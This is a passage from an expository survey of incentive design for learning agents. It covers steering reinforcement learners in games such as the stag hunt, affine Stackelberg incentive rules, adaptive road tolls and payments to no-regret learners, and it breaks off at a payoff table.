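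Huang and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the offers in this game, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The learners had a learning rate of 0.01, and the principal had 500 rounds and a maximum offer of 10. The training also rewarded progress towards the goal in every round, because a reward that comes only after 500 rounds is hard to learn from. The trained strategy led the learners to hunt together from starting points where they would otherwise have learned to gather. A larger $\beta$ generally reduced the gap and raised the total paid.

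### When a successful strategy exists

For natural policy gradient, Huang and colleagues prove that the principal can make the steering gap as small as it likes if the agents start with a positive probability for every action, the goal varies continuously with their policies, and $T$ and $U_{\max}$ are large enough.

The proof constructs offers that, in each round, cancel each action's advantage in the game and replace it with a constant push towards the target. Suppose both stag hunters start at $p=0.5$ with $\alpha=1$, and the principal wants $p=0.9$ after ten rounds. The log-odds have to rise from 0 to $\ln 9\approx 2.2$, or by 0.22 per round. In the first round the game pushes them down by 0.5, so the offer for hunting is $0.22+0.5=0.72$.

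This recipe always works but can be wasteful. From the sixth round on, the players' own payoffs would move them faster than planned towards hunting, so the principal pays them to gather to keep them on schedule. A principal that wanted to save money would stop paying. The theorem shows that a successful strategy exists, and the optimisation searches for a cheap one.

Reaching the target in fewer rounds requires larger offers. In this example, covering the whole distance in one round would take an offer of 2.7, or about 220 if the learning rate were 0.01. The principal can bring $p$ as close to 1 as it likes, but it cannot reach exactly $p=1$ because the log-odds there are infinite.

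The result also holds when the agents misjudge how good their actions are, as long as their estimates point in the right direction on average. The number of rounds then grows with the logarithm of the required precision. The maximum offer in the proof grows exponentially with the number of rounds, but only to cover the unluckiest cases.

### When the principal does not know the learning rule

Suppose the principal has only a finite set $\mathcal F$ of candidate rules. It can simulate each rule as often as it likes, but it has only one run with the real agents and cannot reset them. Huang and colleagues therefore average the same objective over all candidates, weighting each equally, and look for the strategy $\psi$ with the highest average.

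The strategy $\psi$ may use the whole history of policies and offers. The current policy is no longer enough, because a fast learner and a slow learner can have the same policy but respond differently to the same offer. The agents' earlier responses are the only evidence of which kind the principal faces. The principal computes $\psi$ once, in simulation, and does not revise it during the real run. It still learns during the run, because $\psi$ already specifies what to offer after every possible response.

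An average could hide a bad result for one candidate, but a large enough $\beta$ prevents this. Suppose some strategy has a gap of at most $\varepsilon/|\mathcal F|$ for every candidate. With $N$ agents and games of $H$ steps, the principal can never pay more than $U_{\max}NHT$ in total. If

$$\beta\ \ge\ \frac{U_{\max}NHT\,|\mathcal F|}{\varepsilon'},$$

saving the whole of that sum cannot compensate for an average gap above $(\varepsilon+\varepsilon')/|\mathcal F|$. The gap for any single candidate is at most $|\mathcal F|$ times the average, so it is at most $\varepsilon+\varepsilon'$. This is a very cautious bound. For the stag hunt with two candidates and $\varepsilon'=0.01$, it requires a $\beta$ of two million, whereas weights between 20 and 70 were enough in the experiments (which also counted the goal in every round).

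The optimal strategy is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other strategy has gaps and costs at least as low for every candidate and a lower gap or cost for at least one. This rules out waste such as adding the same amount to the offers for all actions, which does not change what these agents learn. Pareto optimality does not ensure that the total cost is reasonable. If the agents give every action a positive probability, even the strategy of never paying is Pareto optimal, because any strategy with a smaller gap costs more.

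When the rule is unknown, a successful strategy exists if the principal can identify the rule and still has time to steer the agents. This means that it has exploratory offers after which the most likely candidate is almost certainly the true rule, and that it can then steer the agents to the target in the remaining rounds from any policy they may have reached.

The first condition holds if, for every policy, there is an offer to which all the candidates predict noticeably different responses. The bound on the number of exploratory rounds then grows only with the logarithm of $|\mathcal F|/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. If $\delta$ is 1%, increasing the number of candidates from two to 59,049 only roughly triples the bound.

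### A few candidates: tracking beliefs

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so the principal needs a shorter summary. With few candidates, it can use the probability $b_t(f)$ of each one given everything observed so far, and update it by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(f)\ \propto\ b_t(f)\,f(\pi_{t+1}\mid\pi_t,\,r+u_t).$$

Offers then depend on the current policy and these probabilities, much as the landlord's offers depended on the interval that might contain the tenant's threshold. Discarding the rest of the history does not make the offers worse.

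Huang and colleagues tested this in the stag hunt with agents whose learning rate varied randomly from round to round. The rate had a mean of either 0.7 or 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the principal saw one sample of it per round. A single sample of 1.0 raises the probability that the mean is 1.0 from 50% to only 62%, but ten samples averaging 1.0 raise it to 99%.

Three strategies were compared from 25 starting points. One was optimal for the slow learners, another was optimal for the fast learners, and the third used beliefs. A run counted as a success if the players' combined payoff ended within 0.01 of the maximum of 10.

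| Strategy | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: total paid | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Optimal for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Based on beliefs | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

The belief-based strategy paid fast learners almost as little as the strategy designed for them, and it rarely failed with slow ones. If both kinds of learner are equally common, it succeeds 93% of the time and pays 8.3 on average, while always using the strategy for slow learners succeeds more than 99% of the time and pays 9.4. A principal that cares mostly about success would therefore do better to assume that agents learn slowly. Part of the shortfall in success may come from the training, which Huang and colleagues describe as not very stable. The theory does not predict a success rate as low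 as 87%.

### Many candidates: exploring first

When there are thousands of candidates, tracking a probability for each is impractical, so Huang and colleagues split the run into two parts. The principal first makes offers designed to reveal the rule. It then picks the candidate that makes the observed responses most likely and steers for the remaining rounds as if that candidate were correct. This gives up the guarantees of the full objective, but the problem becomes much easier because the second part no longer depends on the history.

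In the test, ten agents each chose between two actions, A and B. The principal gained only if all ten chose A, and each initially did so with probability 1/3. The agents had no rewards of their own. Some were "avaricious", meaning that they learned more slowly when the expected payment rose above a threshold, so that the payments would last longer. Each agent's threshold was 0.25, 0.75 or infinite, which gives $3^{10}=59{,}049$ combinations.

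Small offers reveal nothing here, because all agents learn at the same speed until a payment exceeds their threshold. Large offers can slow learning. In the most sensitive setting, an expected payment of 0.25 above the threshold lowered the mean of an agent's learning rate from 1.5 to −1. Since negative rates counted as zero, the agent almost stopped learning.

The designed offers identified the thresholds almost perfectly after 30 rounds, while random offers took more than 300. Over all 500 rounds, the method had gaps and costs close to those of a principal that knew the thresholds from the start. A principal that explored at random for 30 rounds ended up with clearly larger gaps. Huang and colleagues designed this test to make exploration difficult, so it shows how much good exploration can matter in a hard case rather than a typical one.

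### Learning the dynamics from a few observations

If a principal has no list of candidate learning rules, it can estimate the rule from the agents' behaviour. Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues (2024) do this in *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes*, assuming that the principal knows the agents' payoffs and can see their current policies $x$ and how fast these change, $\dot x$.

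The principal first makes small random offers $\omega$ and records the response, then fits a polynomial $p(x,\omega)$ to the observed values of $\dot x$. Four points would normally be far too few, since many polynomials pass through them. The principal excludes most of these by requiring that probabilities stay non-negative and add up to 1, and that each player move towards strategies that raise its own payoff, given what the others do. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) introduced this estimation method and left control for future work.

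To choose offers, Canyakmaz and colleagues use model predictive control, a standard engineering technique. At each step the principal uses the fitted model to predict the next $N$ steps and solves

$$\min_{\omega}\ \sum_{n=0}^{N}\|x_n-x^*\|^2+a\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\|\omega_n\|^2+b\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|\omega_n-\omega_{n-1}\|^2.$$

The three sums penalise distance from the target $x^*$, large offers and abrupt changes in the offers. The principal makes only the first planned offer, then observes the new policies and solves the problem again, so errors in the model do not have time to build up.

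They compared their model with two others in the same controller: a small neural network trained with the same two conditions, and a regression without those conditions. The table shows the average final distance from the target probabilities over 100 starting points.

| Game | Constrained polynomial | Neural network | Unconstrained regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.0002 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
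| Matching pennies | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Rock-paper-scissors variant | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and learners tend to cycle around the equilibrium instead of reaching it. The rock-paper-scissors variant is chaotic, which means that tiny differences in the starting point eventually lead to completely different behaviour. No model can predict such a system for long, but the controller only needs to be right about the near future. The polynomial also had the lowest control cost in every game. In the stag hunt it was about 50, compared with more than 1,000 for the other two models. (These costs are in the controller's own units and are not comparable with the payments that Huang and colleagues report.)

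The stag hunt was a favourable case because the learning rule that Canyakmaz and colleagues simulated there is itself a polynomial. Even so, the average final distance rose to 0.18 when they varied the payoffs across 50 versions of the game, compared with more than 0.5 for the other models.

They also prove that polynomials can approximate any smooth learning rule arbitrarily closely over a fixed period. The bound on how far predictions can drift grows exponentially with time. If the rule's sensitivity to the current policy (its Lipschitz constant) is 1, the bound allows an error in the model to grow by a factor of about 24,000 over eight units of time. The theorem does not specify how many observations are needed to find a good polynomial.

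### Differentiating through the agents' updates

Both methods need a model small enough to plan with. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents MetaGrad, which avoids planning and improves the offers gradually while the agents learn. MetaGrad uses the fact that many artificial agents learn by gradient steps, which are differentiable functions of the rewards.

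Let $\eta$ now stand for the parameters of the rule that sets the offers. The agents act, receive their rewards and update their parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. They then act again with the new policies, and the principal measures its own return $J$. It changes $\eta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\eta J=\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial\theta_i'}{\partial\eta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta_i'}J,$$

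minus the gradient of what the offers cost. The first factor describes how the offers changed agent $i$'s learning, and the second how that change affected the principal.

For example, suppose an agent pulls a lever with probability 0.5, pulling costs it 1, and the principal offers 1 for pulling. Let the agent's parameter be the log-odds of pulling and its learning rate be 1. Raising the offer by 0.1 doesn't change what the agent does in the current round, but it raises the probability of pulling in the next round by about 0.006. A principal that considers only the current round would count the higher payment but miss this benefit.

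Yang and colleagues' main test is a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, but only if a certain number of other agents pull a lever, each losing 1. With five agents, two of whom must pull, the best possible total after subtracting incentives is just under $3\times10-2-2=26$. With ten agents, five of whom must pull, it is just under 40. MetaGrad reached both values. In a smaller version with two agents, it learned to give the one pulling the lever slightly more than 1 and the other nothing.

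A principal that used ordinary reinforcement learning failed in seven of eight runs of this game. Its reward in any episode contained no information about the offers it made in that episode, because the agents responded only later. The one successful run used the same random seed as the search for good settings.

MetaGrad also worked in Cleanup, a game in which someone has to clear waste before apples will grow. One agent learned to clean while the other collected the apples. In a simulated economy, the principal set income taxes and divided the revenue equally, aiming to maximise productivity times equality. MetaGrad's taxes gave better results than the ordinary learner's taxes or US federal tax rates. When the agents had already trained without taxes, MetaGrad still beat the ordinary learner, but welfare collapsed in one of four runs.

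The economy experiments also show how looking only one update ahead, as MetaGrad does there, can lead to later losses. In a run that Yang and colleagues examined closely, MetaGrad first imposed high taxes on skilled agents, which made incomes nearly equal before the agents had reacted. Welfare peaked after about 1,300 episodes. The agents then stopped working as hard, and productivity fell to its lowest point around episode 8,900, before the tax rates adapted and it recovered. A principal that solved the steering MDP would have taken this loss into account when setting the first taxes.

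MetaGrad also needs access to the agents' parameters and gradients. Yang and colleagues suggest that the principal could instead train copies that imitate the agents' behaviour, but they do not test this.

### If the assumptions are wrong

Huang and colleagues assume that the true learning rule is among the candidates. If the closest candidate is slightly wrong, the results get worse gradually, but the guarantee weakens quickly in long runs. Suppose the candidate's predicted probabilities for the next policy are off by at most $\varepsilon_0$ in each round. The error in the expected result is then at most $T\varepsilon_0$ times the largest possible value of the goal, and the error in the expected cost is at most $T^2\varepsilon_0$ times the largest payment per round. With 500 rounds and $\varepsilon_0=0.001$, these bounds allow the expected result to be off by half the largest possible value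 of the goal, and the expected cost by 250 times the largest payment per round.

A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a correct one. Huang and colleagues suggest neural networks as a safe choice, but concede that their exploration method would then be inefficient and that faster methods have no guarantees.

A principal that does not know the agents' payoffs may need to know something about their learning rule. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, study a principal that steers a single no-regret learner through its own moves, without payments. Their benchmark is what the principal would earn by committing to its best fixed strategy if the learner responded optimally. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever the principal does, there is some no-regret learner against which it falls short of the benchmark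 by a constant amount per round in one of the two games, because it cannot learn the payoffs accurately enough.

The result changes if the principal knows more about how the learner updates. For instance, the learner may have two actions and raise its payoff with each update, or it may use a standard gradient method with known step sizes. In either case, the principal can infer the payoffs in a vanishing share of the rounds and then commit to a strategy with a small safety margin.

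Payments give the principal another way to learn. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) combines them with recommendations to the players. The principal does not know the players' payoffs and sees only one outcome per round. Over $T$ rounds, the gap between its result and the best equilibrium shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, and the average payment shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/8}$. Halving the average payment therefore takes about 256 times as many rounds.

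The principal may also be unable to see the agents' policies. Huang and colleagues tested this in a stag hunt on a three-by-three grid, with players whose policies were neural networks with thousands of parameters. The principal saw only the players' moves in 256 recent episodes, and set eight bonuses for reaching the stag or the hares, together or alone. With these bonuses, the players learned to hunt the stag together rather than settle for hares as they did without them. This approach works only if recent behaviour reveals enough about the current policy, which is less likely if the principal can observe only a few episodes.

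Knowing an agent's full policy may not be enough to predict what it learns next. Suppose two Q-learners, each with a learning rate of 0.5, choose between two actions at random, favouring the one with the higher estimated value. One learner estimates both values at 1 and the other estimates both at 3, so each learner chooses each action half the time. If both take the first action and receive a reward of 2, its estimated value rises to 1.5 for one learner and falls to 2.5 for the other. The learner whose estimate rose will take that action more often and the other will take it less often, although they had the same policy and received the same reward.

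The remedy is to include more in the state. For a Q-learner, the value estimates are enough. For an agent whose updates depend on the last $m$ rounds, the state can include the policies and rewards from those rounds, which makes it about $m$ times as large. Huang and colleagues consider this practical for small $m$, but regard the problem as intractable in general for learners with unrestricted memory.

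## Adjusting incentives by feedback

To plan over a learner's state, the principal needs a model of how the agent learns. Engineers often control machines they can't model exactly by measuring what the machine does and correcting it, and a principal can adjust payments in a similar way. *A control-theoretic view on incentives* (Luh, Olsder and Ho, 1982) treats incentives as this kind of feedback. The principal chooses a rule that sets payments based on observed actions, so that the agent's best response is the action the principal wants.

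The idea grew out of the Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, studied a version in which the leader announces its strategy first but acts only after seeing what the follower did. Ratliff and colleagues explain that this gives the leader more influence than choosing a single action in advance. In the usual method, they say, the principal works out which combination of action and payment it prefers, then looks for a rule that makes the agent choose it.

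### A straight-line rule

Suppose an electric utility wants a household to cut its peak consumption by 4 units, and a cut of $y$ units causes discomfort worth $y^2/2$. At a cut of 4, one more unit would add discomfort worth about 4, so the utility offers 4 per unit. The household then maximises $4y-y^2/2$, which is highest at $y=4$.

This costs the utility 16, although the discomfort is worth only 8. It can pay less by subtracting a constant:

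$$u(y)=9+4(y-4).$$

The slope is still 4, so the household still cuts 4 units, but it now receives 9 and is better off by 1. A rule of this form is affine, meaning its graph is a straight line that need not pass through zero. The slope depends on the agent's marginal cost at the wanted action, and the constant sets the total payment.

If the household cuts nothing, the formula gives −7, so the household would owe the utility money. A utility that can only pay could set all negative amounts to zero, and the household would still prefer a cut of 4. Ratliff and colleagues note that control theorists often ignored the requirement that the agent take part voluntarily.

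The utility could also pay 9 for a cut of exactly 4 and nothing for any other cut. But a household that cut only 3.9 units by mistake would lose the whole payment, whereas under the affine rule it would lose 0.4. *Existence and derivation of optimal affine incentive schemes for Stackelberg games* (Zheng and Basar, 1982) favours affine rules partly because they contain no explicit threat. Ho and colleagues point out that a severe threat may not be credible, because carrying it out can also hurt the principal.

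### When an affine rule exists

Zheng and Basar prove that an affine rule can bring about the wanted combination if:

- the principal observes the agent's action exactly;
- it can announce the rule in advance and enforce it;
- the agent's cost is smooth and strictly convex;
- at the wanted combination, the agent's cost changes when the principal changes what it does.

The last condition holds automatically if the principal pays money, but it matters if the principal influences the agent in some other way. The proof uses a graph of cuts and payments. The combinations that the household likes at least as much as a cut of 4 for a payment of 9 form a region with a curved edge, and the affine rule is a line tangent to that edge. The line touches the region at only one point, so every other choice the rule allows leaves the household worse off.

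The method can fail if the cost is not convex. Suppose the first units are the hardest to give up, so that a cut of $y$ costs $4\sqrt y$, and the household can cut at most 9. The marginal cost at 4 is 1, but a payment of 1 per unit makes a cut of 4 the worst possible choice. The household would lose 4, compared with 3 for a cut of 9 and nothing for no cut. Changing the slope or the constant doesn't help, because the household prefers one of the two extremes under any straight-line payment. A payment of slightly more than 8 only for a cut of exactly 4 would still work. *Optimal Affine Leader Functions in Reverse Stackelberg Games*, by Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for one principal and one agent.

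Zheng and Basar also consider a principal that sees only part of what the agent does. For example, the utility's meter may show the household's total cut but not how much of it came from heating ($a$) and how much from laundry ($b$). If the discomfort is $a^2/2+b^2$, the household will divide a total cut of 6 into 4 units of heating and 2 of laundry, because that split causes the least discomfort. The utility can get this split by paying 4 per unit, but it can't get a cut of 3 units from each. The principal therefore has to choose its target from the outcomes that the agent would pick for itself among those that look the same to the principal.

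Private information creates another difficulty. Ho and colleagues study an agent that bases its action on noisy measurements of $n$ unknown quantities. A rule with a fixed slope must then work for every possible measurement, and they can generally guarantee that such a rule exists only if the principal has at least $n+1$ separate instruments to adjust. With fewer instruments, the principal may still succeed by letting the slope depend on its own measurements.

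### Adjusting the rule while agents learn

The utility could calculate the right slope because it knew the household's costs. In *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (2022), Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues instead let the principal find the slopes gradually while many agents learn. They extended the analysis in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (2025).

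Each agent $i$ chooses a number $x_i$ and has a cost $\ell_i(x)$ that may depend on everyone's choices. The principal charges it $p_i$ per unit, where a negative charge is a payment. The principal wants to minimise $\Phi(x)$, which may be the agents' total cost or some other objective, such as the distance from a target. The externality of agent $i$ is

$$e_i(x)=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\bigl[\Phi(x)-\ell_i(x)\bigr],$$

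or the effect of a small increase in $x_i$ on the principal's objective minus its effect on the agent's own cost. In each round $k$, the agents and the principal both make a partial adjustment:

$$x_{k+1}=(1-\alpha_k)\,x_k+\alpha_k f(x_k,p_k),$$
$$p_{k+1}=(1-\beta_k)\,p_k+\beta_k\, e(x_k).$$

The function $f$ is the agents' learning rule, such as each agent's best response to what the others are doing now. The principal does not need to know $f$. It moves each charge part of the way towards the externality it currently measures.

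If this process comes to rest, the outcome is the best possible one. At rest, each charge equals the agent's externality, so

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial x_i}+p_i=\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_i}.$$

A small change in an agent's action therefore changes its bill by exactly as much as it changes $\Phi$. The agents are at a Nash equilibrium, so none of them can lower its bill, and no small change can lower $\Phi$ either. Maheshwari and colleagues assume that $\Phi$ is strictly convex, so a point that no small change can improve is the overall minimum.

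Whether the process comes to rest is a separate question. Their sufficient conditions are:

- For any fixed charges, the agents have a unique equilibrium and their learning leads to it.
- The step sizes $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ shrink slowly enough for the process to reach any point but fast enough for it to settle, and $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ goes to zero. Steps of $k^{-0.6}$ for the agents and $k^{-0.9}$ for the principal meet this condition.
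- If the agents were always at equilibrium, the charges would return to their optimal values after a disturbance.
- Actions and charges stay bounded.

If the charges return only after small disturbances, the process is sure to converge only when it starts close enough to the optimum.

### Tolls on two roads

Suppose drivers choose between a short road and a long one. If a share $x$ of them takes the short road, the short road takes $10+20x$ minutes and the long road takes $25+5(1-x)$ minutes. Without tolls, 80% of drivers take the short road, and both roads take 26 minutes. The average travel time would be lowest, at 23.75 minutes, with half of the drivers on each road.

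Each extra driver slows down everyone already on the same road, so the externality is the road's traffic multiplied by the slope of its travel time. At first this is $20\times0.8=16$ minutes for the short road and $5\times0.2=1$ minute for the long one. Suppose the principal measures tolls in minutes of drivers' time, moves each toll a fifth of the way towards the externality, and then waits until traffic settles.

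| Updates so far | Toll, short road | Toll, long road | Share on short road | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 26.00 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 68% | 24.56 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 61% | 24.04 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 0.8 | 56% | 23.85 |
| In the limit | 10 | 2.5 | 50% | 23.75 |

Small steps matter even though the drivers settle after every toll change. If the principal set each toll equal to the full externality at once, the first tolls would be 16 and 1, and only 20% of drivers would stay on the short road. The externalities would then both be 4, so the next tolls would be equal and 80% of drivers would take the short road again. This cycle would repeat forever.

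Many earlier methods change the incentives in whichever direction lowers total cost, as MetaGrad does by differentiating through the agents' updates. Maheshwari and colleagues show how this can fail, using an example with two identical roads. The travel time on each road, in minutes, equals the share of drivers on it, and a difference in tolls of more than 1 sends everyone to the road with the lower toll. If the tolls are 2 and 0, a small change in them makes no driver switch, so the gradient is zero and the tolls stay where they are. The externality rule still changes the tolls, because it moves each one toward the externality on its road, which is 0 on the empty road and 1 on the full one. If each step covers a fifth of the distance, the tolls become 1.6 and 0.2, then 1.28 and 0.36. The difference is now below 1, so some drivers return to the empty road.

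### Slow agents and wrong measurements

The proof of convergence treats the charges as almost constant while the agents learn. If the agents adapt as slowly as the principal adjusts the charges, the externalities it measures reflect the agents' response to earlier charges, and the proof no longer applies.

In the example with the short and long roads, suppose the principal moves the tolls halfway towards the externalities at each update. If traffic settles between updates, the difference between the tolls reaches its correct value of 7.5 after one update. If the drivers also move only halfway towards their new equilibrium in each round, the principal keeps raising the difference because the short road is still crowded. The difference reaches 11.25, which is 50% too high, and the share of drivers on the short road later falls to 42.5%. The tolls and traffic still settle eventually in this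 example, but the theorem does not guarantee this for other games.

Changing the charges more slowly doesn't help if the agents' learning fails to converge even under fixed incentives, as can happen in matching pennies, where play can cycle. Maheshwari and colleagues concede that their process cannot converge in that case. Their theory also doesn't cover the stag hunt, because that game has more than one equilibrium.

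The stag hunt also shows that externality payments can be far larger than necessary. If a player hunts instead of gathering, its partner gains 5 if the partner is hunting and 2 if the partner is gathering. A principal that paid for these externalities would therefore pay each player 5 per round once both were hunting, although neither would then need payment to keep hunting. (It could instead charge players for gathering and collect nothing while both hunt, but this requires the power to impose charges.) The method minimises $\Phi$, which does not include the cost of the incentives.

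The principal also has to measure the externalities, which generally requires knowing every agent's marginal cost at the current actions. Some problems require much less. To set road tolls, the principal needs only the traffic on each road and how steeply travel time rises with traffic. Suppose instead that it wants to minimise the sum of households' discomfort and a public cost. If each household's discomfort depends only on its own consumption, the principal needs to know only how consumption affects the public cost.

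Feedback does not correct an error in this measurement. Suppose the principal believes that the short road's travel time rises by 10 minutes as its share of traffic goes from 0 to 1, when it actually rises by 20. The tolls then settle with 62.5% of drivers on the short road and an average time of 24.14 minutes. This achieves 83% of the possible improvement, but the tolls match the principal's estimates exactly, so the principal has no reason to change them.

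### Learning the agents' costs at the same time

A principal that can't measure marginal costs may be able to infer them from how the agents respond. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* assumes that the principal knows the form of each agent's marginal cost, such as a polynomial of a certain degree, but not its coefficients.

Suppose a household's discomfort from cutting its use by $y$ units is $cy^2/2$, where $c$ is unknown, and it can cut at most 5 units. The utility offers 3 per unit and the household cuts 1.5 units. The household stops where its marginal discomfort $cy$ equals the offer, so $c=2$, and the utility can get a cut of 4 units by offering 8 per unit. If the utility had offered 20 per unit, the household would have cut 5 units, which shows only that $c$ is at most 4. The framework therefore disregards responses at the limits of what an agent can do.

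With noisy data, the principal needs many responses, varied enough to distinguish one coefficient from another. But the random offers that produce this variety also move the agents away from the target. Ratliff and colleagues describe earlier methods that required permanently varied data, a condition that is very hard to verify. In the new framework, the principal can make random offers less and less often. In round $t$, it makes a random offer if its measure of the information collected so far is below $\sqrt t\,\log t$. Otherwise it uses the affine rule that would be right if its current estimates were correct.

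The number of random offers grows in proportion to the same threshold. If the constant of proportionality were 1, they would take up 9% of the first 10,000 rounds and 1.4% of the first million. The squared error of the estimates shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt t$. Regret, defined here as the sum of the squared differences between the actual and lowest possible social cost, also grows no faster than $\sqrt t\,\log t$. Between round 10,000 and round one million, the bound on the average squared difference falls by a factor of 6.7, so the bound on a typical difference falls by a factor of only about 2.6.

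These rates hold only if the costs satisfy a convexity condition that gives the agents exactly one equilibrium under every affine rule, the target does not lie at the limit of any agent's range, and the agents are at equilibrium in every round. The principal therefore does not need to measure marginal costs, but the framework only covers agents that respond at once. Maheshwari and colleagues let the agents learn, but assume that the principal can measure externalities. A household that looks ahead could also exploit the framework by responding less today to get a higher rate tomorrow.

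If the agents' costs fluctuate from round to round, the noise affects their actions, and ordinary least-squares estimates are wrong even with unlimited data. To correct for this, the principal makes each random offer three times. It combines two of the responses to cancel the effect of the noise and uses the third to check that they are far enough from the limits of the agents' range of actions. This preserves the convergence rates if the fluctuations are small compared with that range.

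Simulations with three agents matched the predicted rates over ten runs. In another test, the true costs involved sines and cosines, but the principal assumed that marginal costs were cubic polynomials. Its offers approached the right values but never reached them, because no choice of coefficients could fit the true costs exactly.

### Several agents with plans of their own

So far each agent has chosen a single number in each round. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, each agent plans in an MDP of its own and does not affect the others, but the principal's reward depends on what they all do together. The principal chooses an extra reward $x_i(s,a)$ for each agent, state and action, and solves

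$$\max_{x,\theta}\ V_P(\theta)-w\,C(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \bigl[V_i(\theta_i;x_i)-V_i^*(x_i)\bigr]\ge 0.$$

Here $\theta$ describes the agents' policies, $V_P$ is the principal's value, $C$ is the cost of the incentives, and $w$ is the weight on that cost. $V_i$ is what agent $i$ earns with its policy, and $V_i^*$ is the most it could earn. No agent can earn more than $V_i^*$, so the condition holds only if every agent responds optimally. The problem is bilevel because the principal's optimisation contains the agents' optimisations.

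The method adjusts the offers and the policies together in small steps. At each step, it gives the condition enough weight to move the agents closer to optimal responses, and otherwise improves the principal's objective. It computes these steps using models of the agents, so the real agents do not have to respond to a long series of trial offers.

Because the method treats the policies as variables, it also gets a signal from offers that are still too small to change behaviour, unlike the small-step methods that Ben-Porat and colleagues criticised. If an action leaves the agent worse off by 1, an offer of 0.6 reduces the violation of the condition from 1 to 0.4.

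The method needs only first derivatives and allows an agent to have several optimal policies, but it assumes that the agent chooses among them in the principal's favour. It also converges only to a stationary point, where small changes to the offers bring no improvement, so a very different set of offers might be better. In a simulated grid world with random movements, the method converged, satisfied the condition and improved the principal's result.

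### Harm that lasts

Pollution can remain after the action that caused it, whereas a driver's effect on traffic ends with the trip. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) simulates a Q-learner that moves along a line towards a goal. The agent can move fast and pollute heavily, move slowly and pollute moderately, or take a detour that lowers its reward but removes pollution. Accumulated pollution harms the principal at every step and again at the end, while the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal quickly.

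Without incentives, the agent mostly learned to move fast, and pollution built up. Helou added a fixed subsidy for the detour, roughly equal to the reward the agent lost by taking it. The agent learned to take more detours early in each episode, final pollution fell, and the combined reward of principal and agent rose significantly. The simulation only compared one subsidy with none, so we can't tell from it how close this subsidy came to the best one.

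A fixed subsidy is probably not ideal when harm accumulates. If a unit of pollution does 0.1 of damage per step until the end of a ten-step episode, removing it before the first step prevents damage of 1, but removing it before the last step prevents only 0.1. The right incentive therefore depends on how many steps remain.

Helou also proposes a more flexible method, which the simulation does not test. The principal first estimates the cost of control of each action in each state by repeatedly halving the range of possible payments, holding each trial offer fixed for a batch of episodes. It then uses these estimates to learn which actions give the highest combined reward. Helou proves that the average loss in combined reward shrinks towards zero if the agent has low regret and exploration keeps reaching every state.

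Each batch must be long enough for the agent to learn how to respond to the trial offer. If the agent's regret over $T$ episodes grows like $T^{\kappa}$, each batch must include on the order of $T^{\alpha}$ visits to every state, with $\alpha$ greater than $\kappa$. For a million episodes with $\kappa=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.75$, this is about 32,000 visits per state, ignoring constant factors.

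## Steering no-regret learners with shrinking payments

The feedback methods need some information about the agents, such as their marginal costs or their responses to test offers. In the steering problem of Zhang and colleagues, the principal knows only one thing about the players' behavior, which is that each player's regret after $T$ rounds is at most $R(T)$, where $R(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. The principal may promise payments but can't impose fines.

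The target is a Nash equilibrium, at first one in which nobody randomises. Steering succeeds if, as $T$ grows, the average payment to each player per round and the average distance between the outcomes and the target both go to zero. In the stag hunt, where the target is for both players to hunt the stag, the second condition means that the share of rounds with any other outcome goes to zero, though the players may still lapse occasionally.

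### Why a fixed total budget runs out

Suppose the principal in the stag hunt has 1,000 to spend and both players gather. A player who switches to hunting alone loses 2, so gathering remains a best reply unless the principal offers a lone hunter more than 2. Suppose also that the players respond to each such offer in the way that costs the principal most, with a player who received it hunting alone and collecting the money while the other gathers. In all other rounds both gather. Each lone hunt costs the principal more than 2, so it can pay for fewer than 500 of them, after which both players gather forever.

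These players still have little regret. When both gather, neither could have done better by hunting. A lone hunter earns more than the 2 it would have earned by gathering. Its partner earns 4 and could have earned 5 plus any offer for joint hunting. If no offer exceeds 3, the partner misses at most 4 in such a round and less than 2,000 in total. Over a million rounds, that averages less than 0.002 per round, and the average keeps falling.

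Zhang and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen for any fixed budget $B$, with players whose regret never exceeds $2\sqrt T$. This bound allows little regret early on, so the players spend the first $B^2$ rounds at equilibria of the game with the offers included, which causes no regret, and begin to drain the budget only afterward.

Real learners would rarely behave like this. The Hedge players in the earlier example switched permanently to hunting after receiving about 1.1 each in payments. But a principal that knows only the regret bound can't rule out this behavior.

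### How large the bonus should be

The principal can avoid the problem by never withdrawing the earlier offer of 2.1 for hunting alone and 0.1 for hunting together. If we write $\alpha$ for the bonus of 0.1, so that a lone hunter receives $2+\alpha$, a player's total reward is:

| | Partner hunts | Partner gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | $5+\alpha$ | $2+\alpha$ |
| Gather | 4 | 2 |

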